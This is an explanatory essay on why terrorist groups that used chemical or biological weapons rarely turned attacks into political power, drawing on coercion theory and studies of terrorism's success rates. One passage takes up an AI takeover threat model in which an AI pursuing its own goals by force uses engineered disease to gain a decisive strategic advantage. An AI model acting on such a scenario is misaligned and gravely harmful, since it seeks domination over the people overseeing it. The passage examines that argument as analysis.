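# Why terrorists holding mass-casualty weapons have rarely achieved political goals

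## How an attack could become political power

A mass-casualty weapon is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could kill or injure very many people at once, even if it harms few when used. Since the 1980s, a few groups and individuals outside government have attacked people with chemical or biological agents for political or religious ends. Governments fear such attacks and spend heavily to prevent them, but as far as anyone knows, none of the attackers gained lasting power from their weapons.

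| User | Agent | Deaths | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, 1984 | *Salmonella typhimurium* | None reported | None announced; the plan was to tip a county election |
| Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic sect in Japan, 1990–95 | Sarin and VX, both nerve agents | 20 in its two deadliest sarin attacks | A utopian society in Japan |
| Sender of the anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Anthrax | 5 | No demand; slogans such as "Death to America" |
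| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006–07 | Chlorine in vehicle bombs | About 100, none traced to the chlorine | An Islamic state in Iraq |
| Islamic State, Iraq and Syria, 2014–17 | Chlorine and sulfur mustard | A handful confirmed | A caliphate |

The Rajneeshees contaminated restaurant food with salmonella to keep voters at home, and 751 people fell ill. Aum's sarin killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground and 7 in the town of Matsumoto. These figures come from Zanders (1999), *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Salmonella is a common cause of food poisoning, and Zanders distinguishes such materials from the warfare agents that armies develop, so it is only loosely a mass-casualty weapon. The Rajneeshee case is still relevant because the cult had a political goal and a definite idea of how the poison would help achieve it.

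The Soufan Center, a security research organisation, counts 15 chlorine bombings in Iraq between October 2006 and June 2007, while *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (Binder, Quigley and Tinsley) puts the number nearer 20. The explosives caused the deaths, and the gas added nothing to the toll. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts* (Strack, 2017) explains that the containers spread the gas badly and that the heat and pressure of the blast weakened a chemical that was not very toxic to begin with.

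Al-Qaeda in Iraq later formed the core of the Islamic State, which made its own sulfur mustard, a blister agent, and fired it in mortar bombs and rockets. Strack records 76 chemical attacks by the group, many of them known only from unverified reports in local news and social media. Binder and colleagues count 37 possible attacks. The attacks killed few people but harmed many. A bombardment of the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu, with mustard in at least 27 of its 42 projectiles, killed two children and injured thousands of people, according to the UN News article *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. The group's leaders authorised the weapons and paid fighters extra for using them, according to UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated the group's crimes in Iraq.

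The Islamic State, in the last row of the table, ruled a large territory for a time, but it did not gain that power through its chemical weapons. In Strack's account, the group took Mosul first, and the city's laboratories, nearby stocks of chemicals and the safety of uncontested ground then allowed it to make mustard.

There have been many smaller incidents besides these five. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* lists 565 events between 1990 and 2020, of which 434 involved chemical agents and 123 biological ones. The most common chemical entry is an unidentified poison. Such lists also mix motives. Zanders reviewed an earlier survey and found that many entries looked more like murder, suicide or extortion for money than political acts.

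The puzzle also bears on an argument about artificial intelligence. Some people who write about AI risk hold that an AI system pursuing its own goals by force would not need to outmatch humanity at everything. A small lead in one field where attack beats defence, such as engineered disease, might give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world against all opposition. Tokyo's commuters had no defence against Aum's weapon, yet Aum gained no political power by using it. How much this counts against the argument depends on the stage at which Aum and the other groups failed, and on whether an AI would fail at the same stage.

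### Damage and success

Terrorism is deliberate violence by non-state actors against civilians, meant to influence an audience beyond the victims. Some entries in the table fall outside that definition. Binder and colleagues find that the Islamic State used its chemicals almost entirely on or near battlefields, often against soldiers. Official lists use a looser definition. The United States government designates any group that deliberately attacks noncombatants, even one that mostly fights soldiers, so studies that rely on its list include such groups too.

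*Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms, 2006) distinguishes combat effectiveness, which is how much damage an attacker inflicts, from strategic effectiveness, which is how far the attacker achieves its stated political aims. News coverage of an attack tends to conflate the two. Aum killed people in Tokyo and injured more than 5,500 others, but Abrahms codes the group as having made no progress towards its aim of a utopian Japan. He excludes campaigns that seek only money or the release of prisoners. He also excludes attention and recruits, though he grants that terrorism often brings both. These can help a group survive, but a group that governs nobody and has changed no policy does not yet have political power.

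### Coercion and brute force

An attacker can turn damage into power through brute force or coercion. The standard account of how they differ is Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy. Brute force means taking or destroying something directly, without needing the victim's consent. An army that occupies a province or wipes out a garrison uses brute force, and it only has to be stronger than whatever stands in its way. Coercion means getting someone to do what you want by threatening harm that they can avoid by complying. Coercion depends less on the attacker's strength than on what the victim wants and fears.

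Schelling wrote that "brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." In his example from unarmed combat, a heavy blow disables a man, who must then be carried to jail, while a painful hold can make him walk there himself. Most of what political groups want also requires someone else to act. A government must withdraw troops, release territory or change a law, and killing people in an underground station does not in itself accomplish any of these.

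Only the expectation of further harm can coerce a target, because the target can no longer avoid the harm already done. An attacker who uses his whole stock of weapons in one strike therefore loses his leverage, unless the target believes he can make more. The target must also know what the attacker wants and believe that the harm will stop if it complies. Schelling called the attacker's believable promise to stop the "corresponding assurance". Without that assurance, the target has no reason to comply, because it expects to be harmed whatever it does.

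Whether an attack changes policy also depends on who it hurts. The bombing of London in 1940 terrified people in the streets, but in Schelling's reading, Churchill's government saw a few casualties mainly as a cause of inefficiency, not as a reason to change course. Terrorists face the same problem when they hurt passengers and office workers to influence a cabinet.

A terrorist group nearly always wants its target to change what it is doing. This is compellence, and it is harder than deterrence, which only requires the target not to do something. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) traces the distinction to Schelling's 1960 work and notes that researchers have studied deterrence far more. Compellence makes it harder to assure the target that giving in will end the demands. A guard who says "stop or I shoot" proves his good faith by standing still, but a man who says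 "move back a mile or I shoot" must also persuade his opponent that he will not ask for a second mile. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) quotes a passage in which Schelling says that only a long record of kept promises is likely to persuade the opponent of this.

Whether a bargain is possible depends on what the attacker wants. A limited aim is a demand that the target could grant and survive, usually over territory or the presence of troops. A maximalist aim is a demand that the target's political system or values be transformed or destroyed. Examples include Aum's utopia, a Marxist revolution in Greece and an Islamic state in Egypt. Abrahms also counts the wish to annihilate a country because of its values as maximalist. For mass-casualty weapons, it helps to treat the aim of destroying a population as a separate, eliminationist category, because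 a state could conceivably surrender its constitution, but no concession would satisfy an attacker who wants everyone dead.

### The steps from weapon to power

An attacker who takes the coercive route has to get through six steps.

1. **A working weapon.** The attacker must make or obtain it, deliver it, and be able to do so again. In Aum's first attempt with sarin the sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated its own operators.
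2. **A known attacker.** A government cannot yield to someone it cannot identify.
3. **A clear demand.** The target has to know which act of its own would end the attacks.
4. **A believable assurance.** The target has to expect that compliance will in fact end them.
5. **A target that prefers to yield.** Even a clear and honest demand fails if granting it would cost more than enduring the threat.
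6. **The means to hold the gain.** Somebody has to govern the territory or enforce the concession after the shock wears off, against enemies who want it back. The Islamic State appears to have stopped making chemical weapons when it lost Mosul in 2017.

Other kinds of attacker need fewer of these steps. One who relies on brute force can skip the middle four and needs only a working weapon and the means to keep what it seizes. The Islamic State used mustard partly in this way. The OPCW, which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, found reasonable grounds to believe that the group's units fired it at the Syrian town of Marea on 1 September 2015, during an assault meant to capture the town (OPCW, 2024). An attacker who only wants to kill needs only a working weapon.

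### When a target yields

A piece of arithmetic shows how the middle steps fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real campaign. Let *H* be the harm that the attacker threatens and *C* the cost of granting the demand, both in the same units. Let *p* be the probability that the harm comes if the target refuses, and *q* the probability that it comes even though the target complies. Refusal then has an expected cost of *pH*. Compliance costs *C* for certain, plus *qH* for the risk that the attacker strikes anyway. A target that simply wants the smaller loss yields when *pH* is greater than *C* + *qH*, or

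*H*(*p* − *q*) > *C*.

Suppose the demand costs the target 30 (*C* = 30) and the attacker carries out its threat against a defiant target six times in ten (*p* = 0.6). If the threatened harm is 100 and the attacker is fairly trustworthy (*q* = 0.2), the left side is 100 × 0.4 = 40. That exceeds 30, so the target yields. If the attacker is less trustworthy (*q* = 0.5), the left side drops to 10 and the target refuses. Doubling the harm to 200 raises the left side only to 20, and the target still refuses. The harm would have to exceed 300 before yielding made sense. At *q* = 0.6, no amount of harm would make the target yield, because it would expect the same harm whether it yielded or refused.

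The same inequality explains other failures on the list. If nobody knows who the attacker is or what it wants, the target can do nothing to lower its risk, so *p* and *q* are equal and the left side is zero. If the demand would harm the target at least as much as the threatened attack, the target refuses even a perfectly reliable attacker, since *p* − *q* cannot exceed 1. Maximalist demands often fail for this reason, because a state will usually accept a bombing rather than abolish itself.

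Real governments don't decide by calculation alone. They get angry, and they worry that a concession will encourage other groups to try the same thing (which belongs in *C*). The sum also treats *H* and *q* as independent, but a more terrible attack may persuade the target that the attacker will never stop. In that case extra destruction raises *q* as well as *H*, and can make a concession less likely.

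There is some evidence for a link of this kind among states. Cebul and colleagues argue that a rational target considers how likely the challenger is to carry out its threat if the target refuses, and how likely it is to make no further demands if the target complies. Power makes the threat more believable but the promise of restraint less believable, because a strong challenger can easily make new demands. They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers varied which side had the stronger forces in the region and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam. When China was stronger, respondents believed its threat more and its assurance less. A record of restraint restored some of the trust, and people were more willing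 to give way when they believed both the threat and the assurance.

The participants were members of the public judging an invented dispute between two governments, so the result shows the direction of the effect but little about its size among real leaders. But when states actually try coercion, Pauly (2025) finds in *The Art of Coercion*, even strong ones succeed only about a third of the time. He attributes much of this failure to targets expecting punishment whether or not they comply. A group that has just released nerve gas on a commuter line has much less evidence of restraint to offer than a state that can point to treaties it has kept.

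## How often terrorism has achieved its stated aims

Political scientists' estimates of how often terrorist groups get what they demand range from about half of campaigns to fewer than one aim in ten. Nearly all the groups they counted fought with guns and bombs, so the figures give a base rate for terrorism in general. A mass-casualty weapon might raise or lower a group's chances.

### The view that terrorism pays

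The highest figure comes from *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (Pape, 2003). Pape collected every suicide attack he could find worldwide from 1980 to 2001, 187 in all, and found that nearly all belonged to organised campaigns for a declared political goal. Eleven campaigns had ended by the end of 2001. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, five more were still running, so they had no outcome to score.

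In six of the eleven campaigns, the target government changed its policy in the direction the group wanted. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, got American and French troops out of Lebanon and later won a partial Israeli withdrawal. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement, gained two partial Israeli withdrawals and the release of its spiritual leader from prison. The Tamil Tigers, separatists in Sri Lanka, obtained talks about sovereignty. The other five campaigns brought no noticeable concession.

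Pape counted such different outcomes together because he wanted to explain why suicide attacks were becoming more common, so he asked what the groups could reasonably have learned from experience. A leader choosing between methods will be encouraged by any concession that seems to follow from the attacks, even one far short of the demand. To guard against wishful thinking, Pape checked whether outside observers and leaders of the target state interpreted the events as the groups did. He considered coercion clearly responsible for the policy change in only three of the six cases.

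He also doubted that bigger campaigns would win larger concessions. Most of the gains were modest and did not affect the target's core security or wealth, and the target could have reversed most of them. Suicide bombers inflict low to medium levels of punishment, and modern states have often endured much worse for interests they value highly. His argument does not settle how a state would respond to the far greater punishment that a mass-casualty weapon could inflict.

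*The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) explains how a weak group might extract concessions. A government knows that its enemies have reason to exaggerate, so it gives little weight to a group's claim to be strong and determined. An attack is harder to fake, because the group loses lives and money and exposes its members to arrest, and a half-hearted group could not keep that up for long. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning evidence that is believable because a bluffer could not produce it. In the earlier inequality, the signal raises *p*, the target's estimate of the harm that follows refusal, but does not lower *q*, the risk of harm after compliance.

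Kydd and Walter's opening examples include American marines leaving Beirut and captors freeing a hostage in 2004 after Philippine troops left Iraq. Such examples show that governments sometimes give way, but can't show how often.

### Three successes in 42 attempts

Abrahms argued in 2006 that the belief that terrorism works rested on formal models, single case studies and a few famous victories. Even Pape's sample was narrow, because ten of the eleven campaigns had targeted Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, and six had targeted Israel alone.

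To avoid selecting groups by their results, Abrahms studied all 28 that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. On average they had been active since 1978, so they had had plenty of time to make progress. He took their 42 stated aims from standard reference works and compared each with what had happened.

Abrahms graded the outcomes on a four-step scale: "total success", "partial success", "limited success" and "no success". Total success meant that the group fully attained its aim, and no success meant that it made no perceptible progress. He counted total and partial successes as successes, and limited ones as neither success nor failure.

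Several of Abrahms's other scoring rules favoured the terrorists. He credited every success to terrorism, even where something else, such as a peace process, might have contributed, and he deducted nothing when an attack provoked a damaging response. The groups still achieved only 3 of their 42 aims, or 7 percent. Adding the four limited successes brings the figure to 17 percent. For comparison, he cites a study that found economic sanctions, widely regarded as a weak instrument, succeed 34 percent of the time.

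All three successes concerned territory. Hezbollah had two, the withdrawals of the peacekeepers in 1984 and of Israel in 2000. The Tamil Tigers had the third, a partial one, because they controlled land. Only eight of the 42 aims were territorial, so the success rate for that type was three in eight.

Abrahms reports that maximalist aims failed in all 22 cases, but his own list contains 25. The lower figure apparently leaves out three aims, held by Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and the Colombian guerrilla group FARC, that he graded as limited successes. None of the 25 succeeded by his standard, but "0 of 22" makes the record look slightly bleaker than his grading does. The remaining nine aims, such as breaking the American alliance with Israel, fit neither type, and the groups achieved none of them.

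Abrahms thought that a group's choice of victims predicted its success better than the group's aims did. Using a database of incidents kept by RAND, an American research institute, he separated groups that mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets, such as Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers, from groups that mostly attacked civilians. On his list, the first kind achieved 3 of their 14 aims, and the second achieved none of their 28. The second figure is more relevant to terrorism in the strict sense of violence against civilians, though three of those 28 aims met with limited success, including al-Qaeda's aim of expelling the United States from the Persian Gulf.

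Three successes are weak evidence for a rule about targets. If targets made no difference and the three successes had fallen at random among the 42 aims, the chance that all three would land among the 14 on the military side is about 3 percent. But that figure treats the successes as independent, which they hardly are, because two of the three belong to Hezbollah. The chance that two successful groups drawn at random from the 28 would both be among the nine that mostly attacked soldiers and officials is nearly 10 percent. The pattern is therefore suggestive but could be luck.

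A later study by Abrahms (2012) covers 125 campaigns and finds that those directed at civilians were significantly less effective than guerrilla campaigns against military targets. According to Marsden's review, *The effectiveness of terrorism*, Abrahms also took into account each side's fighting capacity and the scale of the group's objectives. Abrahms's explanation is that governments infer from attacks on their civilians that the attacker wants to destroy their society, whatever its stated aims. Alternatively, groups with poor prospects may be more likely to attack civilians in the first place.

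### How groups end

The State Department's list cannot include a group that won and disbanded before 2001. Jones and Libicki avoided this problem in *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008) by starting with all 648 groups they could identify from the period 1968 to 2006. They excluded groups that were still active and groups that broke up while their members kept fighting under other names. For each of the remaining 268, they asked what mainly ended its terrorism.

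| Main reason the group ended | Share of the 268 |
|---|---|
| It turned to non-violent politics | 43% |
| Police or intelligence services arrested or killed key members | 40% |
| It achieved its goals | 10% |
| Military force defeated it | 7% |

Jones and Libicki count about 27 of the 268 groups, or ten percent, as victorious. They call it victory whenever a group's goals came about, whoever was responsible, so the total doesn't measure how often violence succeeded. Several groups that wanted an independent Armenia, for example, disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed, though they had played no part in the collapse.

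In another respect, the 10 percent may be too low, because some groups in the "politics" row stopped fighting under peace settlements, which can contain real concessions. But the row also includes groups that changed nothing, such as a French left-wing group that briefly took up terrorism in 2001 to protest the war in Afghanistan.

The victories come to about 4 percent of all 648 groups, though some of the groups still active in 2006 could have won later. The underlying database tracked only international incidents until 1998, so it probably misses many groups that operated within a single country.

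No religious group in the data ended in victory. Jones and Libicki use Aum as their main example of a group ended by policing. They also find that most groups that moved into politics had narrow goals, which matches Abrahms's result for territorial aims.

*Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters* (Coe, Schram and Yoo, 2024) cites nine studies, the newest from 2016, for the conclusion that terrorists' stated demands "are almost never met". One of the nine is Audrey Kurth Cronin's 2009 book on how terrorist campaigns end. Coe, Schram and Yoo accept the conclusion but dispute what it implies about whether terrorism works.

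### What counts as success

Pape's and Abrahms's findings are much closer than their headline figures suggest. In only one of the eleven campaigns Pape examined did the group fully achieve its territorial goal, a rate of 9 percent. Including partial achievement of a territorial goal raises the figure to four in eleven, or 36 percent. It reaches six in eleven only if talks and the release of a prisoner also count.

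Krause (2013), in *The Political Effectiveness of Non-State Violence*, argues that scholars throughout the debate select different cases and set different thresholds for success but hardly disagree about what happened. Abrahms replied on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, that Krause had mischaracterised the literature. He maintained that terrorists almost never attain their political demands and that the tactic itself is to blame. Krause's point accounts for most of the gap between 7 percent and 55 percent, but it doesn't refute Abrahms's claim about civilian targets, because Abrahms compares groups by a single standard.

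Hamas's success rate can vary greatly depending on the threshold for success. Pape identifies four suicide campaigns by the group in the 1990s. The table below scores each campaign by Pape's standard and by whether it achieved either of the aims that Abrahms lists for Hamas, a state in all of historic Palestine and the destruction of Israel.

| Hamas campaign | What Israel did | Any concession? | Stated aim achieved? |
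|---|---|---|---|
| April 1994 | Sped up a delayed withdrawal from Gaza | Yes | No |
| October 1994 to August 1995 | Agreed to leave some West Bank towns months earlier than it had said was possible | Yes | No |
| February to March 1996 | Made no concession | No | No |
| March to September 1997 | Released Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the group's spiritual leader | Yes | No |

Three of the same four campaigns count as successes by the first standard, and none do by the second. Abrahms, who grades a group's aims rather than its separate campaigns, credited Hamas with limited success on statehood and none on destroying Israel.

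It is doubtful that terrorism produced even the three concessions. Israel had already agreed to the two withdrawals under the Oslo Accords, so the bombings could at most have sped them up. It released Yassin to recover agents whom Jordan had captured after they tried to assassinate another Hamas leader. Pape accepts the usual view that American and Jordanian pressure led to the release. He also notes that Israeli settlement in the occupied territories almost doubled over the same period.

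Thomas (2014), in *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, instead measures whether terrorism makes governments in African civil wars more likely to negotiate with rebel groups or grant them concessions. Rebels who used more terrorism did better by this measure. She argues that such attacks undermine a state's ability to win the war and so push it towards conciliation. But offering talks commits a government to much less than giving up territory, and rebels in a civil war usually also have fighters in the field, which gives the government another reason to negotiate.

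Counting publicity, recruits and money as successes, which Abrahms did not do, would lower the standard for success even further. The United Nations General Assembly invited the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat to address it within about two years of the killing of eleven Israeli team members at the 1972 Munich Olympics. Krause distinguishes such gains by who receives them. Extra members and funds benefit one armed group, whereas a withdrawal of enemy troops benefits the whole movement to which the group belongs.

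Coe and colleagues look instead at the people who fund and shelter the attackers. Their model places policies along a line, with the government's ideal at one end, the terrorists' near the other and the supporters' in between. With invented numbers, the government's ideal might be 0, the supporters' 3 and the terrorists' 10. The supporters are closer to the government than to the terrorists, so they don't want the terrorists to win. But they can still pay for attacks until the government moves to, say, 2, and then stop paying. The group runs short of money with its demand for 10 unmet. A study that compares stated aims with outcomes would record a failure, even though the supporters got most of what they wanted.

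Abrahms had considered a version of this objection in 2006 and rejected it, arguing that terrorists usually share the goals of the moderates around them and differ in their faith in violence. But Coe and colleagues conclude that in the two campaigns they examine, those of Hamas and the Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, supporters wanted far less than the group did. Governments made concessions that satisfied the supporters but not the group, and both the violence and support for it then fell.

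The two cases illustrate the theory but are too few to show how often it holds, and Coe and colleagues count concessions that were only plausibly, and only partly, a response to the attacks. They also acknowledge that the concessions may be worth less than what the attackers' supporters suffered during the campaign. The mechanism requires a population that the government can win over. If an attacker has no such following, the government can placate only the attacker, and governments have almost always refused attackers' full demands.

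## Whether the method fails or weak groups choose it

A low success rate alone does not show that terrorism is a poor method. Groups that bomb civilians may differ from other groups in size, money, support and aims, and any of these differences could explain their failures. A selection effect is a distortion caused by systematic differences like these between the cases being compared.

### How the sample can mislead

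Perhaps weak groups choose terrorism because they cannot field an army. Martha Crenshaw wrote in 1981 that calling terrorism a weapon of the weak was "hackneyed but apt", a remark Young quotes in *Weapon of the Weak?*. *Twisting Arms and Sending Messages*, an article on terrorist tactics in civil war, describes rebels as typically weaker than the government they want to coerce.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose weak groups achieve their aims 5 percent of the time and strong groups 30 percent, whatever method they use. Suppose also that 90 percent of terrorist groups are weak, but only 30 percent of other groups are. With 200 groups of each kind, the successes come out like this:

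| | Weak groups | Strong groups | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use terrorism | 9 of 180 | 6 of 20 | 15 of 200 (7.5%) |
| Use other methods | 3 of 60 | 42 of 140 | 45 of 200 (22.5%) |

Terrorism makes no difference to a group's chances in this table, since weak groups succeed 5 percent of the time in both rows and strong groups 30 percent. It appears to cut those chances by two-thirds in the last column only because weak groups choose it more often. Researchers control for strength by comparing weak groups with weak ones and strong groups with strong ones, which works only as well as they can measure strength.

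Abrahms compared terrorism's success rate of 7 percent with a rate of 34 percent for economic sanctions. Governments impose sanctions, and a government can usually threaten and offer far more than an underground group can, so the gap reflects the actors' strength as well as their methods.

Official lists can also bias the results. Abrahms studied groups designated since 2001, which makes terrorism look less successful by leaving out groups that had already won and disbanded, but more successful by leaving out groups that the police had already broken up. The net effect is probably modest, since Jones and Libicki included groups that had ended and still found few victories. Cronin re-examined the same groups and found that less than 5 percent had prevailed, according to a passage by Abrahms that the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*. Even these counts may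 omit some victories, because people tend to stop calling a movement terrorist once it governs a country.

Another selection effect is specific to mass-casualty weapons, which may appeal most to groups whose aims no government could grant. A group that wants to govern a province has more reason to avoid nerve gas than a sect that expects the world to end, because it will need the province's people and foreign governments to accept it afterwards. If most people who seek these weapons have aims that can't be granted, they would fail with any weapon, and their failures would be weak evidence of what the same weapon could do for someone with a limited aim. But groups with limited aims may have avoided these weapons because they judged, correctly, that using them would not help.

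### Rebels who used terrorism and rebels who did not

In *Do Terrorists Win?*, Fortna (2015) tried to make a fairer comparison by studying only rebel groups strong enough to fight a civil war, which left out tiny cells that would fail by any method. Of the 104 groups she studied, all fighting in 1989 or later, 24 used high-casualty terrorism, and none of those won outright. Rebels who did not use it won about 20 percent of the time, according to Slate (2015).

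Her narrow definition of terrorism covers groups that systematically bombed civilian targets such as buses, restaurants and markets (*Replication Data Notes for “Do Terrorists Win?”*). Shelling a town or bombing an army base does not count. Her main measure also leaves out seven groups that attacked only civilian infrastructure, such as power stations and pipelines, where casualties are rare.

Fortna then controlled for other things that might decide a war. Her data include the rebels' strength relative to the government, whether they wanted independence or a transformed society, and whether several rebel groups were fighting at once. The data also cover the country's population, income, terrain and level of democracy.

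With such controls in place, wars in which rebels used terrorism lasted longer. At any given moment, such a war was about 41 percent as likely to end as a comparable war without terrorism (a hazard ratio of 0.41). Fortna interprets this to mean that terrorism may help a rebel organisation survive at the expense of its political goals. But the causation could also run the other way, if rebels turn to terrorism in wars that are already long.

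Her model puts the probability of a peace agreement at 1.0 percent for rebels who used terrorism and 6.6 percent for those who did not. For a rebel victory, the figures are 0 and 3.4 percent. Both victory figures are far below the raw victory rate of about 20 percent, probably because the data set can divide a war into several observations and marks the one in which the war ended. If so, the model's probabilities apply to a single observation, not to a whole war. They would be useful for comparing the two kinds of rebel but would not give a group's overall chance of success.

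The difference in victories is also imprecise, with a p-value of 0.20. A gap at least this large would turn up about one time in five even if terrorism had no effect on the chance of winning. Fortna's evidence that terrorism makes a rebel victory less likely is therefore weaker than "none of the 24" suggests.

Relative strength did not predict which rebels used terrorism. That undermines the explanation in the invented example, at least for civil wars. If 60 percent of both kinds of group had been weak, both would have succeeded 15 percent of the time, and any gap between them would need another cause. Fortna (2023), in *Is Terrorism Really a Weapon of the Weak?*, returned to the question using measures of deliberately indiscriminate attacks on civilians. She examined all rebel organisations from 1970 to 2013 and measured their strength in many ways. She found "virtually no evidence" that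 weaker groups were more likely to use terrorism, as she writes in a blog post on the study, *Is Terrorism a “Weapon of the Weak”?*

Data on civil wars leave out groups too weak to fight one, and the weakness explanation is most plausible for those groups. A group's strength can also change during a war. Researchers have linked attacks on civilians to losses of fighters and equipment, according to Good Authority's *Debating the benefits of rebel brutality*. If rebels turn to terrorism when they start losing, a single rating of their strength could miss the decline.

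Fortna's result also depends on which groups she counts as terrorist. The African National Congress (ANC), which fought white minority rule in South Africa, is one of the seven groups she classifies as non-terrorist under her main measure. Slate notes that the ANC bombed civilian targets in the 1980s and eventually achieved nearly all its goals. Counting it as terrorist would add one of the period's great political successes to the terrorist groups' record.

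Fortna's data also exclude wars that ended before 1989, including those in which colonies won independence. According to Slate, she concedes that the French withdrawal from Algeria may be an example of terrorism succeeding.

In other places, her coding favours the rebels. For example, she credits the Provisional IRA with the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, although the original data recorded its war as fading away in 1993. But the Tamil Tigers appear as defeated. The Sri Lankan government destroyed them in 2009, three years after Abrahms had credited them with a partial success.

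Abrahms (2011), in *Does Terrorism Really Work?*, reviewed a decade of research and concluded that escalating to terrorism makes governments less willing to make concessions. Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that the non-violent ones were more likely to win concessions. But they counted attacks on soldiers together with attacks on civilians, so their result is about violence in general. It may also reflect selection, if peaceful movements form more easily where a government is already inclined to compromise.

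### When attacks on civilians bring gains

Two studies of African civil wars between 1989 and 2010 suggest that violence against civilians can benefit the groups that use it. Thomas recorded what 106 rebel groups demanded each month and what their governments offered. Forty-five of the groups had used terrorism. She compared the number of successful terrorist attacks each group carried out in its own country each month with what the government did the following month.

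When a group had carried out no attacks, her model gives about a 30 percent chance of formal talks in the next month. The chance nearly doubles after ten attacks and reaches about 88 percent after twenty. Few groups ever attacked that often, and the average was 0.36 attacks a month, so the estimates for the most violent months are uncertain.

A group that carried out ten attacks in a month also received substantial concessions at 1.89 times the rate of a group that carried out none. To test whether rebels were winning only minor concessions, Thomas excluded those on security, supplies and procedure, such as a change of venue for talks. The effect shrank but remained. Her coefficient implies that ten attacks multiply the rate of political concessions by about 1.6.

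Thomas argues that terrorism weakens a government's hold on the population. When rebels kill people who cooperate with the government, others see that the state cannot protect them and may turn to the rebels for safety. Soldiers who retaliate indiscriminately push still more people away. Her example is Boko Haram, an Islamist group in Nigeria. Its attacks showed that the army could not protect civilians, the army killed many civilians in its crackdowns, and the government repeatedly offered talks.

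This argument applies poorly to mass-casualty weapons because it relies on selective attacks, in which people can stay safe by refusing to help the government. Gas and disease harm bystanders as well as collaborators, and Thomas acknowledges that indiscriminate terrorism can backfire.

The prospect of talks could also cause the attacks, because a group that expects talks might attack more often beforehand to strengthen its position. Looking at the month after an attack does not rule this out. Thomas also tried gaps of two and three months, but a group may see negotiations coming well over three months ahead.

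In *Too Much of a Bad Thing?*, Wood and Kathman (2013) looked instead at how many civilians the rebels deliberately killed. A negotiated settlement became more likely as the killing rose to a moderate level, and less likely when it rose much further. In their Good Authority article, they put the turning point at about 400 deaths a month. This is only a rough estimate, since Wood wrote in an earlier post, *Doing Well by Doing Bad*, that killing might become counterproductive as it approached thousands a month.

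Wood and Kathman suggest that killing civilians shows the rebels are prepared for a long war and hurts the government more than it hurts the rebels, because the government has to keep order to win. Past the turning point, rebels may become so confident of victory that they reject the government's offers. Wood and Kathman report preliminary evidence that settlements become rarer past that point because rebel victories become more common.

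A successful mass-casualty attack might kill more than 400 people in a day, but their curve does not apply to it because their figure is a monthly rate of killing by insurgents at war. A sect that releases gas once has no army to exploit the disorder.

The conflict with Fortna's findings comes partly from what each study measures:

| Study | Violence measured | Gain measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
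| Fortna (2015) | Systematic high-casualty bombing of civilian targets | How the war ended | Fewer agreements, no outright victories |
| Thomas | Successful terrorist attacks in a month | Talks and concessions in the next month | More of both after more attacks |
| Wood and Kathman | Civilians deliberately killed | A negotiated end to the war | More likely up to a point, then less likely |

Suppose rebels bomb markets for ten years, attend four rounds of talks, win the release of some prisoners and are then crushed. Thomas would record several gains and Fortna would record a defeat, and both would be right.

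This does not explain why Fortna disagrees with Wood and Kathman, since all three looked at how wars ended. Their different definitions may help explain it. Fortna's measure concerns bombs, so rebels who massacred villagers with rifles and machetes but planted no bombs would count as non-terrorist. Wood and Kathman would count them among the most violent. Groups whose brutality seems to help them in Wood and Kathman's study could therefore be in Fortna's comparison group.

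Thomas offers a different explanation for her disagreement with Abrahms. His 2012 study excluded groups fighting long civil wars, while hers covers only those groups. Rebels at war can back their terrorism with soldiers and territory. None of these studies isolates what terrorism achieves for groups that have neither, such as the Rajneeshees, Aum and whoever sent the anthrax letters.

### Whether groups want what they demand

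All of these comparisons assume that a group's stated aims are its real ones. Abrahms disputes this and argues against what he calls the Strategic Model of Terrorism, the view that groups attack civilians because it is an effective way to win political demands.

In *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), Abrahms listed seven habits that this model struggles to explain. Terrorist groups reject compromises offering significant concessions, for instance, and their political programmes keep changing. They often attack rivals that share their programme more than they attack their declared enemy. They also refuse to disband after years of failure, or even after their grievance is resolved. He concluded that people take part mainly for social solidarity, meaning close ties with other members.

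In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, Gwern adopts this view, quotes Abrahms's list, and adds evidence about recruits. Many joined through friends or relatives, and some described the group as a family. He also cites a RAND study of al-Qaeda in Iraq's financial records, which found that members gave up at least half their lifetime income by joining, even after counting the money the group paid to the families of dead and imprisoned members.

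A companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, reports that only about 35 percent of the attacks in one large database injured anyone. Individuals with ordinary weapons and little preparation have killed more people than most organised groups have, yet the groups keep choosing elaborate, difficult methods. Gwern infers that killing is not what matters most to them. If so, an exotic weapon might appeal to a group because planning to use it is exciting, whether or not it would bring political power.

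This argument has several weaknesses, but if it is right, the failures of terrorist groups are poor evidence about what violence can achieve, because the groups were not seriously trying to achieve political goals.

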